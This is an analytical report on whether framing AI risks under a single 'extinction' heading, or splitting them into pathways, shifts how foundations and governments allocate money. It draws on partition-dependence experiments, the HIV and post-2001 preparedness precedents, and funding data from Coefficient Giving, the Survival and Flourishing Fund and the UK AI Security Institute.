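The idea grew out of research on pensions. Many American employees decide how to divide their retirement savings among the funds in their employer's plan. Benartzi and Thaler (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, found that some of them follow a "1/n strategy", splitting their contributions evenly across the n funds on offer. Whatever their tolerance for risk, someone who does this puts 80 percent into shares if the plan has four share funds and one bond fund, but 20 percent if it has one share fund and four bond funds.

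Later evidence suggests that the menu of options has a weaker effect. *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans* used the records of more than 570,000 savers in 639 plans. Most split their money evenly, but only among the funds they had picked, usually fewer than four, and a longer menu didn't lead them to pick more. A donor who narrows a long list of causes to a few favourites may be similarly unaffected by how the list was written. A board that has to fill in a budget row for every programme is in a different position, because leaving a row at zero is conspicuous.

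The experiments on university financial aid are closer to that situation. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, asked 121 people at Wesleyan University in Connecticut to recommend how to divide a hypothetical aid budget of $42.6 million among six bands of family income. One group saw five bands up to $75,000 and one above it, while the other saw one band up to $75,000 and five above it. The researchers told both groups that they could give any band 0 or 100 percent.

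| Who divided the money | Share for families on $75,000 or less, five low bands | Share for the same families, one low band |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students in the original study by Fox and colleagues | 95.9% | 47.7% |
| Wesleyan participants who saw one list | 94.7% | 49.4% |
| Wesleyan participants who saw both lists | 93.0% | 51.7% |

Both groups wanted to favour poorer families, but the choice of bands still moved about $19 million. The last row comes from a second experiment, in which 98 people saw the two lists side by side and used the last digit of their student number to decide which one to fill in. They could see that the bands were arbitrary, but knowing this made no detectable difference. Students on financial aid, who presumably had stronger views about it, were affected as much as everyone else.

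Part of this behaviour may be reasonable. People who see five bands for poorer families might infer that the university has many such applicants, or that whoever wrote the list thinks the distinctions matter. Xing and colleagues mention research on whether people treat categories as information. A foundation's board could make a similar inference from a list of four AI pathways, but would be mistaken if a consultant had chosen the headings for convenience.

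The effect varies a lot between settings. In *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, Li (2022) repeated three of the original experiments with 607 Americans recruited online. The two financial aid groups differed by 2.12 standard deviations, which is still very large, compared with 3.54 in the original. Zax, Bass and colleagues ran another version three times, with 300 participants in total, in which people chose sweets from bowls that grouped the varieties differently. They found no clear effect.

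There is only weak evidence that professionals are immune to the effect of grouping. Fox and colleagues found a smaller effect among people who knew more about wine, the subject of their experiment, but Li could not reproduce this. In *Corporate Capital Allocation*, Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) found that head offices of real companies divided investment too evenly among their business units. Office politics could explain this, since the heads of weak divisions lobby for money. But experienced managers who allocated capital in an imaginary firm, with nobody to lobby them, were also swayed by how the firm was organised into divisions and subdivisions. This is probably the most relevant evidence for a foundation with several programmes.

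### "AI" as one line or four

The nearest parallel to AI risk is an experiment on charities, also by Fox and colleagues. Participants divided a hypothetical donation among one international fund and four local ones. When all five were listed separately, the local funds together received 79 percent on average. When the local funds were grouped under a single "local" heading, they received 45 percent. If people treated the AI pathways the same way, listing them separately would greatly increase the total for AI.

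Li found a much weaker effect here, 0.43 standard deviations compared with 1.34. If the spread of answers was similar in the two studies, grouping moved about 11 percentage points of the money instead of 34. The task may also have confused people. In the grouped version, they first divided 100 percent between the two kinds of fund, then another 100 percent among the funds under the larger heading. A reviewer quoted in Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022) doubted that most participants would understand that the second 100 percent was only a part of the first.

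Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend on four dangers: nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and AI. After thinking carefully about returns, the board would give AI 40 percent. If it instead split the money equally between the lines on its list, AI would get 25 percent as one line out of four, or 57 percent as four lines out of seven.

| Effect of the list | AI as one line | AI as four lines |
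|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $40 million |
| A third of the way to equal shares | $35 million | $45.7 million |
| All the way to equal shares | $25 million | $57.1 million |

The bottom row resembles the original charity study, where people split the money almost equally, and the middle row is closer to the replication. Even in the middle row, the wording of the list shifts almost $11 million, which is more than many organisations working on a single pathway could hope to receive. Neither list is neutral, because AI gets too little when it is listed on one line and too much when it is listed on four.

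Inside an AI programme, the same drift would probably favour spending on misalignment, because technical researchers have more names for their work, such as interpretability, robustness and oversight of AI systems, and each name can become a budget line.

This is a prediction, because no published experiment appears to have asked people to divide money between AI pathways under different headings. The effect should be weaker for a board that has estimated what the next dollar would achieve on each budget line. It could be stronger for a board that uses the same list to judge how likely each danger is and then to divide the money, because lists also influence probability judgements. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* notes that a 2025 replication found weaker effects on these judgements than the original research.

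Warning the board probably isn't enough, since the Wesleyan students who saw both lists did no better. A foundation could ask two groups of staff to divide the same money independently, one with AI as a single budget line and the other with AI split into four. If their totals for AI differ by $20 million, the staff don't yet have a firm view of the returns, and they should develop one before anyone sets the budget.

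### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of the extinction label worry instead that it draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and disinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that focusing on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also thought the more apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and shouldn't distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

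In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Each group read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

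The existential headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the critics are right about readers, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table shows the ratings for those harms.

| Question about immediate harms | First test | Repeat, June 2024 |
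|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How significant would they be? (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the large number of tests, only the +0.18 is statistically significant, and it is the opposite of a distraction effect. The −0.42, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed significance and disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample. These results are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people noticeably less worried about bias or job losses, but they can't show what years of such coverage would do.

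People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They also rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is strange if one of the outcomes is the end of humanity. This suggests that a funder shouldn't treat these ratings as a measure of how much funding people think each problem deserves.

The extinction label may not attract much attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. In a separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. But AI might affect two of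 those problems, so its low ranking partly reflects how the question divided them up. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and communications groups and are looking for messages that build support for regulation. A campaigner can use their results to choose a heading, but a voter who is angry about jobs may not support spending on engineered pathogens.

### Opinions are not budgets

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for AI regulation and willingness to sign a petition, but not how people would divide money. This matters because a person can raise their concern about extinction from 4 to 5 and leave their concern about bias at 8, while a research council with a $50 million budget can't give one of them an extra $10 million without spending less on something else. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as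 proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but they show that only for readers' opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the agendas of institutions.

Critics have mostly worried about institutions. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees warnings about existential risk as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. Thorstad argues that the warnings help companies look responsible and escape pressure over the harm they do now. How concerned readers are has little bearing on either claim.

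In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues looked for signs that concern about existential risk distracts politicians from other AI harms, and found few. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding. They also point out that the total amount of money and attention needn't be fixed, since alarm about one danger can lead people to look at others. One of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the examples are easy to check.

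These examples rule out the strongest version of the claim, that present harms are ignored, but they are much weaker evidence about how much is spent on them. Funding for AI ethics could have grown and still be smaller than it would have been if nobody had talked about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, such as whether to spend effort on removing bias from training data. An experiment could measure part of this effect by showing people the headlines Hoes and Gilardi used and then giving them a fixed sum to divide among AI projects. The best available evidence on how governments and large donors behave comes from other fields, where a single category suddenly attracted a lot of money.

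### American preparedness after 2001

Before the attacks of September 2001, American emergency planners generally favoured an "all-hazards" approach, building plans and skills useful in any disaster. Afterwards Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 2003. Congress also funded large new grants to help states and cities prepare for terrorism. In the 2005 budget, the three main terrorism grants came to about $2.4 billion, roughly 13 times the $180 million or so for the main all-hazards planning grant.

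The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in July 2005 that nearly three-quarters of the department's grant money for emergency services went to programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. Twelve of the 15 disaster scenarios the government used for planning were attacks. In August, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and critics blamed the slow federal response partly on this emphasis. In 2006 Congress gave FEMA back much of the responsibility for preparedness it had lost in the reorganisation.

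It is less clear that spending on terrorism took money from other disasters. Most of the terrorism money was new, and the general planning grant stayed level between 2004 and 2005, then grew to about $300 million by 2008. Much of what the terrorism grants paid for, such as radios and training in running a large emergency, is also useful in a flood. The auditors found that most of the abilities the department wanted local services to have would help with both terrorism and other disasters. Some cuts also had other causes. In February 2001, seven months before the attacks, the Bush administration proposed ending Project Impact, a scheme to help communities reduce disaster damage.

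The terrorism heading clearly determined where new money went. It is less clear whether all-hazards planning would have received more without that heading, because Congress might not have spent the $2.4 billion on preparedness at all. All-hazards planning more plausibly lost staff time, since the same local officials had to write both the terrorism plans and the flood plans.

### HIV and other health aid

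Researchers have studied displacement more carefully in the case of HIV. In 2003 President Bush announced a plan to spend $15 billion on HIV over five years, mainly in Africa. In 2008 Congress authorised up to $48 billion for another five years, including some money for malaria and tuberculosis. People working on other health problems complained that they were losing funding to HIV.

In a 2008 article in *Health Policy and Planning*, the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman used donors' spending from 1992 to 2005 to examine whether aid for HIV had displaced aid for other health causes. HIV's share of health aid grew rapidly while aid for population programmes, such as family planning, stagnated. In several African countries, HIV aid roughly equalled or exceeded the whole national health budget. But total aid for health and population quadrupled over the period, so funding for some other causes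 could grow even as their share shrank. Shiffman concluded that displacement was probably happening, and that the growth in total aid had lessened it.

Trends like these can't separate displacement from a loss of interest in family planning that would have happened anyway. In a 2011 article in *Social Science & Medicine*, Grace Lordan and colleagues tried to isolate displacement by testing whether a country that received more HIV aid received less aid for other things, after allowing for differences between countries and years. They found displacement of aid for malaria and general health systems, with a large effect for malaria, but none for tuberculosis. This is better evidence than the trends, though donors might still have had other reasons to move money in the same years.

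A well-funded health programme can also harm other programmes without taking their money, by hiring their nurses. Karen Grépin reported in *Health Affairs* in 2012 that HIV aid seemed to reduce childhood vaccination in some African countries, especially those with the fewest health workers. The aid may also have improved some services for pregnant women, such as blood tests, which HIV programmes need anyway.

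### How far the two cases apply to AI

In both cases, the general measure struggled to compete for funding. Planning for all hazards and strengthening health systems help with many dangers, but neither has a frightening name or victims who campaign for it. Broad measures against AI risk, such as incident reporting, have a similar disadvantage, which strengthens the case for giving them a common fund.

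The shortage of nurses also has a close equivalent in AI safety, which has few experienced researchers and grantmakers. A sudden increase in spending on misaligned AI could draw people away from work on power concentration even if its budget stayed the same, so funders checking for displacement should look at job changes as well as spending.

HIV funding differs from AI risk funding in other ways. HIV was killing millions of people a year, and drugs that kept patients alive already existed, so much of the increase in funding responded to a real need and a proven treatment. Researchers could also compare dozens of countries that received different amounts. AI risk has a few large funders and no comparable treatment, so it is much harder to tell whether spending changed because of a badly chosen heading or a sensible change of priorities.

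Terrorism competed for money with separate problems such as floods, and HIV with diseases such as malaria. "Extinction risk from AI" competes with present harms in the same way, but it also includes several different risks, such as misaligned AI and AI-made pathogens. A famous label could help all the risks it covers by attracting new donors, as total health aid grew during the years of the HIV campaign. Power concentration would benefit least, because many of those donors wouldn't recognise it as an extinction risk.

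## How have philanthropic funders grouped these risks, and where did the money go?

A few donors provide most of the money for this work, and they publish enough data to show which headings they use and how quickly funding under each has grown. It is much harder to tell whether the headings caused the growth. Donors were already putting several AI risks under one heading in 2015, eight years before the extinction statement, and the biggest increases came two or three years after the statement.

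### From Musk's gift to the cryptocurrency boom

In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI safe. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reports that 37 projects would share $7 million over three years. One project aimed to teach AI what people prefer from their body language, which is work on misalignment. Another looked for ways to keep robots and intelligent weapons under human control, which bears on both misalignment and arms races. Both fell under the programme's single aim, which *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) describes as "keeping AI robust and beneficial". The institute's campaigning was more specific, and its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) lists an open letter for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons separately from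 the grants.

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. The institute had originally planned to give out about $6 million, so this contribution probably explains most of the difference.

These were large sums for the time. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* reports that in 2014 the field consisted mainly of two groups, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with misaligned AI. In 2016 MIRI's budget was only $1.75 million. The 2015 programme came to about $2.3 million a year and supplied most of the money for technical research at universities.

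*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* collects estimates for the following years. Total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. By 2019, donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good per dollar, were giving about $40 million a year. These figures cover research on risks from advanced AI but not work on fairness, privacy and disinformation, so "AI safety" was already narrower than "harm from AI".

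The largest gift of the period was a cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. Its nominal value was $665 million, roughly twice what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety in total by the time of the overview. That year MIRI also received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

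### FTX and the 2023 statement

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was briefly one of the field's biggest donors. Its Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had given about $32 million to AI safety projects by August, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. At that pace it would have given over $60 million a year. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, the fund closed, and many recipients had to return grants received after 11 August.

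The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction six months later. If the statement had quickly changed Open Philanthropy's giving, 2023 and 2024 should stand out from the earlier trend. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 earlier grants, fitted a straight line to the annual totals and predicted $105 million for 2025, in 2020 dollars. The same line implies $80–90 million for 2023. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety that year, and *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts its 2024 figure at $63.6 million, also below the line.

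The line is only a rough guide, because it explains 40 percent of the variation between years and Open Philanthropy often commits several years of funding at once. The two analyses may also have drawn the boundary of AI safety differently. But there is no sign of a sudden increase. The organisation was not short of money either. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* reports that its annual giving to all causes had nearly doubled in two years, to more than $750 million.

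On the narrower count, which gives $46 million for 2023, AI funding rose 38 percent in 2024. Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, reports $168 million for AI in 2024, but that figure covers a wider category that includes security and building up the field. Comparing it with the $46 million would wrongly suggest that funding nearly quadrupled after the statement.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has a longer consistent record. The table adds up the rounds listed in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and takes the 2025 figure from a later announcement. The totals include some funding for other causes.

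| Year | Total |
|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter only) | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million |

The total more than doubled in 2023, the year of the statement, but this is weaker evidence that the statement had an effect than it seems. The money came in two rounds of about $21 million each. A round currently takes six to eight months, so if earlier rounds were similar, evaluators were probably already working on the first 2023 round when the statement appeared. The total fell by 43 percent in 2024.

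Two new programmes from AI companies fit the timing better. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced $10 million for AI safety, mainly to develop better ways to test models. In December OpenAI announced another $10 million for technical research, such as interpretability. The heads of several of these companies had signed the statement. The companies also had a commercial reason to look responsible while governments were considering regulation. Together, the two programmes were smaller than FTX's grants in half a year.

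### Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity programmes

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran AI and biosecurity as separate programmes. It still has a team for each, and its president, Emily Oehlsen, oversees both. The figures below come from an update the organisation wrote in about September 2026.

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity | AI money per biosecurity dollar |
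|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | $5.60 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | $5.40 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | More than $150 million so far | See below |

Dividing the two 2026 figures gives about $6.70, but one is a forecast for the whole year and the other is spending in only part of it. If the $150 million for biosecurity covers eight months and spending continues at the same pace, the full-year total will be about $225 million and the ratio will fall to $4.40. The figures are consistent with a modest shift in either direction. From 2024 to 2025, when both figures cover full years, the two programmes grew almost equally fast.

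A few large grants can change the totals a lot. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It also recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is about as much as all of that year's biosecurity grants up to then. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be deceptive, will get more than $70 million over two years. Both grants are mainly for preventing misalignment. Epoch AI's $68 million over three years is harder to assign to one pathway, because data on AI progress is useful for planning against all of them. Coefficient Giving's update doesn't divide the AI total by pathway, so readers can't calculate from it how much went to misalignment.

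A growing share of the money has gone to technical research. Coefficient Giving says its technical safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If the wider AI totals include all of this money, the team's share rose from 27 to 45 percent. Staff had concluded that more capable models made it easier to run useful safety experiments, and that researchers now lacked money and people more than ideas.

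Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the growth in AI spending. The first is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did. Oehlsen now does too, because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, the leading companies' revenue growth and her own daily use of the technology. The second is that Coefficient Giving expects many new donors. Charities need time to hire and plan, so it wants to build them up before that money arrives.

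*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) reports one estimate that about $370 billion in philanthropic assets could fund $37 billion to $100 billion a year in giving across all causes. If AI safety received 3 percent of the lower figure, it would get more than the $1 billion Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. How much will reach the field is highly uncertain, since donors may sell their assets slowly, hold on to the money, or prefer other causes.

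Neither reason refers to the extinction label, and the two don't fully explain why the biosecurity programme grew just as fast in 2025. It may have grown partly because biosecurity is also partly an AI programme. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* page for biosecurity lists viruses engineered with AI tools among the biggest new threats, along with mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules. At the time, the team expected to direct over $100 million in 2026, and it had passed $150 million by about September.

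Open Philanthropy also classed some work on biological risk as AI spending. Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records one such grant, of $37,000, to measure how well groups of experts do on a virology test designed for AI models. The purpose was to show how much AI might help with dangerous biology. The 2025 ratio of $5.40 for AI per dollar of biosecurity therefore doesn't compare spending on misalignment with spending on AI-made pathogens. Some of the biosecurity money would also be useful against natural pandemics.

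Having one person in charge of both programmes could help Coefficient Giving catch conflicts between pathways. But to speed up decisions, it now requires only one person besides the investigator to approve a typical grant, so staff would have to notice a conflict and refer it upwards.

### How 80,000 Hours split its AI entry

80,000 Hours influences careers more than grants, but its list of problems shows how a broad heading can leave out some risks. It had ranked "risks from artificial intelligence" first since 2016. In June 2025, it acknowledged in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* that its article under that heading had mainly concerned misalignment, in which an AI's goals conflict with human interests.

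The update added a separate article on power concentration, under the name "AI-enabled power grabs", and placed it near the top. 80,000 Hours had previously listed "risks of stable totalitarianism" as an emerging challenge, but wanted to focus on the scenarios it considered most urgent and to include dangerous concentrations of power short of totalitarianism.

Because so few people work on power grabs, 80,000 Hours thinks it might be even more important for people to consider that problem than AI takeover. But it also says power grabs might not add much danger if people dealt properly with the other problems on the list.

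The same update merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict, because a nuclear exchange is a large part of what makes such a war so dangerous. It split AI because a single article no longer covered the subject adequately, so 80,000 Hours evidently had no general preference for longer or shorter lists. Both reasons are sensible, although someone who works on preventing nuclear accidents in peacetime might reasonably object to losing a separate entry.

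The update also removed broad approaches such as improving how institutions make decisions. 80,000 Hours still considers them very important, but had found it difficult to rank methods against the problems they are meant to solve. A foundation that budgets by pathway has the same difficulty with broad measures.

### Money for power concentration and arms races

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has come closest to reserving money for work on power concentration. In 2024 it created a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, each with three evaluators, alongside a Main Track with six. The fund explains on its *S-Process Tracks* page that people tend to associate freedom and fairness with opposite sides in politics, so a committee seeking consensus may neglect both. In its 2026 guidance, the fund asks Freedom Track applicants how to "avoid concentrations of authority" in governments, companies or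 elsewhere.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund sends every eligible application to the evaluators on all three tracks. Each evaluator estimates how much good another dollar to each applicant would do, and software turns the estimates into recommended grants. This is unusually close to the marginal rule in economics. The fund also includes a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's estimates. The table, in millions of dollars, uses the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

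| Who recommended the money | 2024 plan | 2024 result | 2025 plan | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 3–10 | 11.78 | 6–12 | 14.97 |
| Freedom Track | 1–3 | 3.29 | 2–4 | 13.99 |
| Fairness Track | 1–3 | 2.26 | 2–4 | 1.80 |
| Simulated average | No figure | 1.69 | No figure | 3.58 |

Most of the large increase in Freedom Track funding in 2025 probably didn't go to work on power concentration. The track's largest recommendation was $1.56 million for MIRI, which mainly works to prevent a misaligned AI from killing everyone. Forethought, whose researchers study AI-enabled coups, got $103,000 in total, of which $6,000 came from the Freedom Track evaluators. The fund says evaluators crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that the tracks became less meaningful.

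Grouping applications by the purposes applicants chose gives a different result. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million, those aimed at both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million, and those aimed at neither received $18.91 million. Choosing both purposes gets an applicant the attention of two specialist panels, so the $10.71 million probably also overstates how much work was about freedom.

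One possible explanation for the MIRI grant is that the Main Track found it awkward to fund MIRI, because two of the track's six evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the organisation. The Main Track recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. Even so, the example shows that a reserved budget protects a pathway only if someone checks what the money pays for, rather than relying on the name of the track.

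Biosecurity received far less than AI in the same round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified the 89 recipients from their websites and estimated that about $29.4 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. Almost all of the biosecurity money went to SecureBio and to SecureDNA, a DNA-screening project that received its grant through SecureBio. The analysis suggests that the fund used to spend more on nuclear war and other risks, but its author had not examined earlier years in the same detail. Some of the groups funded for that work have also moved into AI, so the fund may still be supporting them under a different category.

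The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is a much bigger source of possible funding. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* notes that it granted only $7.6 million in 2024. The billion dollars covers several programmes, including medical research and the economic effects of AI. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, describes the programme closest to catastrophic risk, for which the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. It starts with four areas:

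- preventing engineered pandemics
- protecting critical computer systems
- making AI models safe and keeping them under human control
- understanding how AI affects young people

Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes that its early team thought success depended mainly on alignment but now sees it as only one part of the problem. The programme therefore separates misalignment from pathogens, but has no heading for power concentration or arms races. Cybersecurity may help with both by making models harder to steal. The foundation plans to add more areas, but funding work on power concentration would be awkward for it because some of that work would examine OpenAI's power.

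Funders rarely give arms races their own heading, which is unsurprising because arms races are a risk factor. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a separate $4.1 million round for what it calls flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms in AI chips that could help countries or companies prove they are keeping to agreed limits. The fund supports other relevant groups through its ordinary rounds, such as the Oxford China Policy Lab, which received $719,000 in 2025. These amounts are small compared with Coefficient Giving's spending, some of which may also help to calm races without being labelled that way.

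### Did the extinction label move the money?

The label could have brought more money to AI safety as a whole or shifted money between pathways. Each claim needs its own evidence, because total funding could double without any pathway's share changing.

Timing is the main problem for the claim about the total. FTX collapsed on 11 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the statement followed on 30 May 2023. Annual totals can't separate the effects of three events so close together, particularly when one of them removed a major donor. Some important funding also came before the statement, including the £100 million that the British government announced for an AI taskforce five weeks earlier.

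Funding also influenced how the risks were labelled. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $4.0 million in April 2023, a month before the statement. In a later review of its progress, Open Philanthropy cited headlines about the organisation as evidence that its early funding had raised awareness. Because donors funded some of the talk of extinction, a simple correlation between that talk and AI safety grants would be weak evidence that the talk attracted the grants.

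There are at least five other explanations for the growth, and the evidence for them varies:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT made AI progress obvious | Coefficient Giving cites rapid progress and its staff's own use of AI | Open Philanthropy's AI giving stayed below trend in 2023 and 2024 |
| Shorter timelines | Coefficient Giving's main stated reason | Biosecurity grew as fast in 2025 |
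| Donors had more money | Coefficient Giving is expanding its work on global health and farm animals too | AI grew faster than total giving |
| More staff to make grants | Coefficient Giving still describes staff time as its main constraint | Hiring is partly a result of deciding to spend more |
| Covid-19 drew attention to pandemics | Could explain some interest in biosecurity | Coefficient Giving's biosecurity spending doubled only in 2025 |

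Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, an increase of a little more than 50 percent. If its AI funding had also grown by 50 percent, it would have risen from $168 million to $252 million. It reached $351 million, so overall growth doesn't explain about $99 million of the $183 million increase. The same calculation for biosecurity leaves $20 million of its $35 million increase unexplained. Shorter AI timelines could account for some of both, because better AI models may also make it easier to design a pathogen.

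Staffing affects how much money funders grant. A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A jump in grants may therefore reflect successful hiring rather than a new view of the danger. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might focus on creating organisations that could use more money later. About six months later, Coefficient Giving expected its AI spending to nearly triple.

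The best direct evidence of influence comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund writes in its guidance that freedom and fairness matter "especially now that leading experts" have acknowledged an extinction-level threat from AI. It also quotes the 2023 statement in full to introduce a 2026 round on human self-enhancement, such as ways to raise human intelligence so that people can keep up with AI. It expects to give $2 million to $4 million in that round. So at least one funder uses the label to justify its choices, including for causes that few of the signatories probably had in mind. But Tallinn was supporting work on existential risk long before the statement, and he might have funded the same projects without it.

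The evidence about shares of funding is even weaker. Coefficient Giving's ratio of AI to biosecurity barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but this isn't a good test because the statement mentions pandemics as well as AI. A better test would compare misalignment, which fits the extinction label, with power concentration, which mostly doesn't. If the label affected how funders divided money between the two, misalignment's share should have grown after May 2023 at funders who took the label seriously, but not at similar funders who ignored it. Published totals don't separate the two pathways, so a researcher would have to classify several years of grants one by one, probably using the original applications.

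Even a clear change in shares of funding could have another cause, such as a shortage of good proposals on power concentration. To rule this out, the researcher would need rejected applications as well as successful ones, and ideally notes from the time showing what the funder considered. Interviews years later would be less reliable, because donors may remember the explanation that became popular.

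An experiment would be cheaper, and an adviser could run it with the many new donors who are expected. The adviser could randomly give some donors a proposal headed "extinction risk from AI" and others a proposal with the same projects and evidence but a separate heading for each pathway. Donors in both groups could give any amount to any project. The difference in total donations would show whether the single label attracts more money, and the difference in how donors divided it would show which pathways gain or lose funding under that label.

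## How do governments and AI companies divide the risks?

Governments and AI companies have mostly split the risks into categories, because an official who has to write a test or a rule needs to know exactly what to look for, while a donor can support work on "AI risk" without defining it precisely. Their categories cover misaligned AI and AI-made pathogens fairly well but largely leave out arms races and power concentration.

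### From Bletchley Park to the AI Security Institute

The British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, five months after the extinction statement. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, groups the summit's risks under two headings. "Misuse" covers cases where AI helps someone do harm, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack. "Loss of control" covers danger from advanced systems that people would want to align with their intentions. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, to avoid duplicating their work.

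Arms races and power concentration appeared neither under the two headings nor among the topics left to others. The introduction also described the aim as combating misuse "by non-state actors", which includes terrorists but not a government that uses AI to suppress its opponents. This wording may have been diplomatic, since many of the guests were governments. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, noted that the headings also omitted interactions between many AI systems, which some researchers expect to be a source of existential risk. The two retaliation systems in the arms race story are an example, because together they started a war even though no terrorist misused them and neither was trying to escape.

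CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* points out that the summit's emphasis on extreme risks was controversial. The government had already backed this emphasis with money in April 2023, when it announced £100 million (about $125 million at the time) for a taskforce on the most capable models. This was more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year, although the taskforce was also supposed to help Britain adopt the technology. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute's job is to test new types of AI and do basic research on how to keep people safe.

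In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would stop working on bias and free speech.

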